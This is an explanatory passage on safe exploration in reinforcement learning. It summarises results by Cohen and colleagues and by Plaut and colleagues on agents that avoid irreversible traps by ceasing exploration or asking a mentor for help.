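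The theorem doesn't say how soon this happens, and it doesn't apply to agents that may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0 until some unknown time, after which it gives 1. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this time never comes. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does better never to try it again, because another attempt is worth at most 0.455 and the first action is worth 0.5. Such an agent might miss something better forever, but that may be reasonable if it keeps the agent alive.

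Another response is to let the agent hand control to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, does this when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple environment with irreversible states, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to environments with infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so falling into a trap counts against the agent even if it does its best from there. The agent's average loss relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. The bound on the average loss shrinks slowly when describing a state takes many numbers.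 With ten numbers, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 10²² times as many steps, ignoring constants.

Even an average risk per step that approaches zero may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe averages 1/√T per step over T steps, it approaches zero as T grows, but a million steps would still bring 1,000 catastrophes on average if the agent could survive them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee, that the chance of any catastrophe during the run approaches zero.
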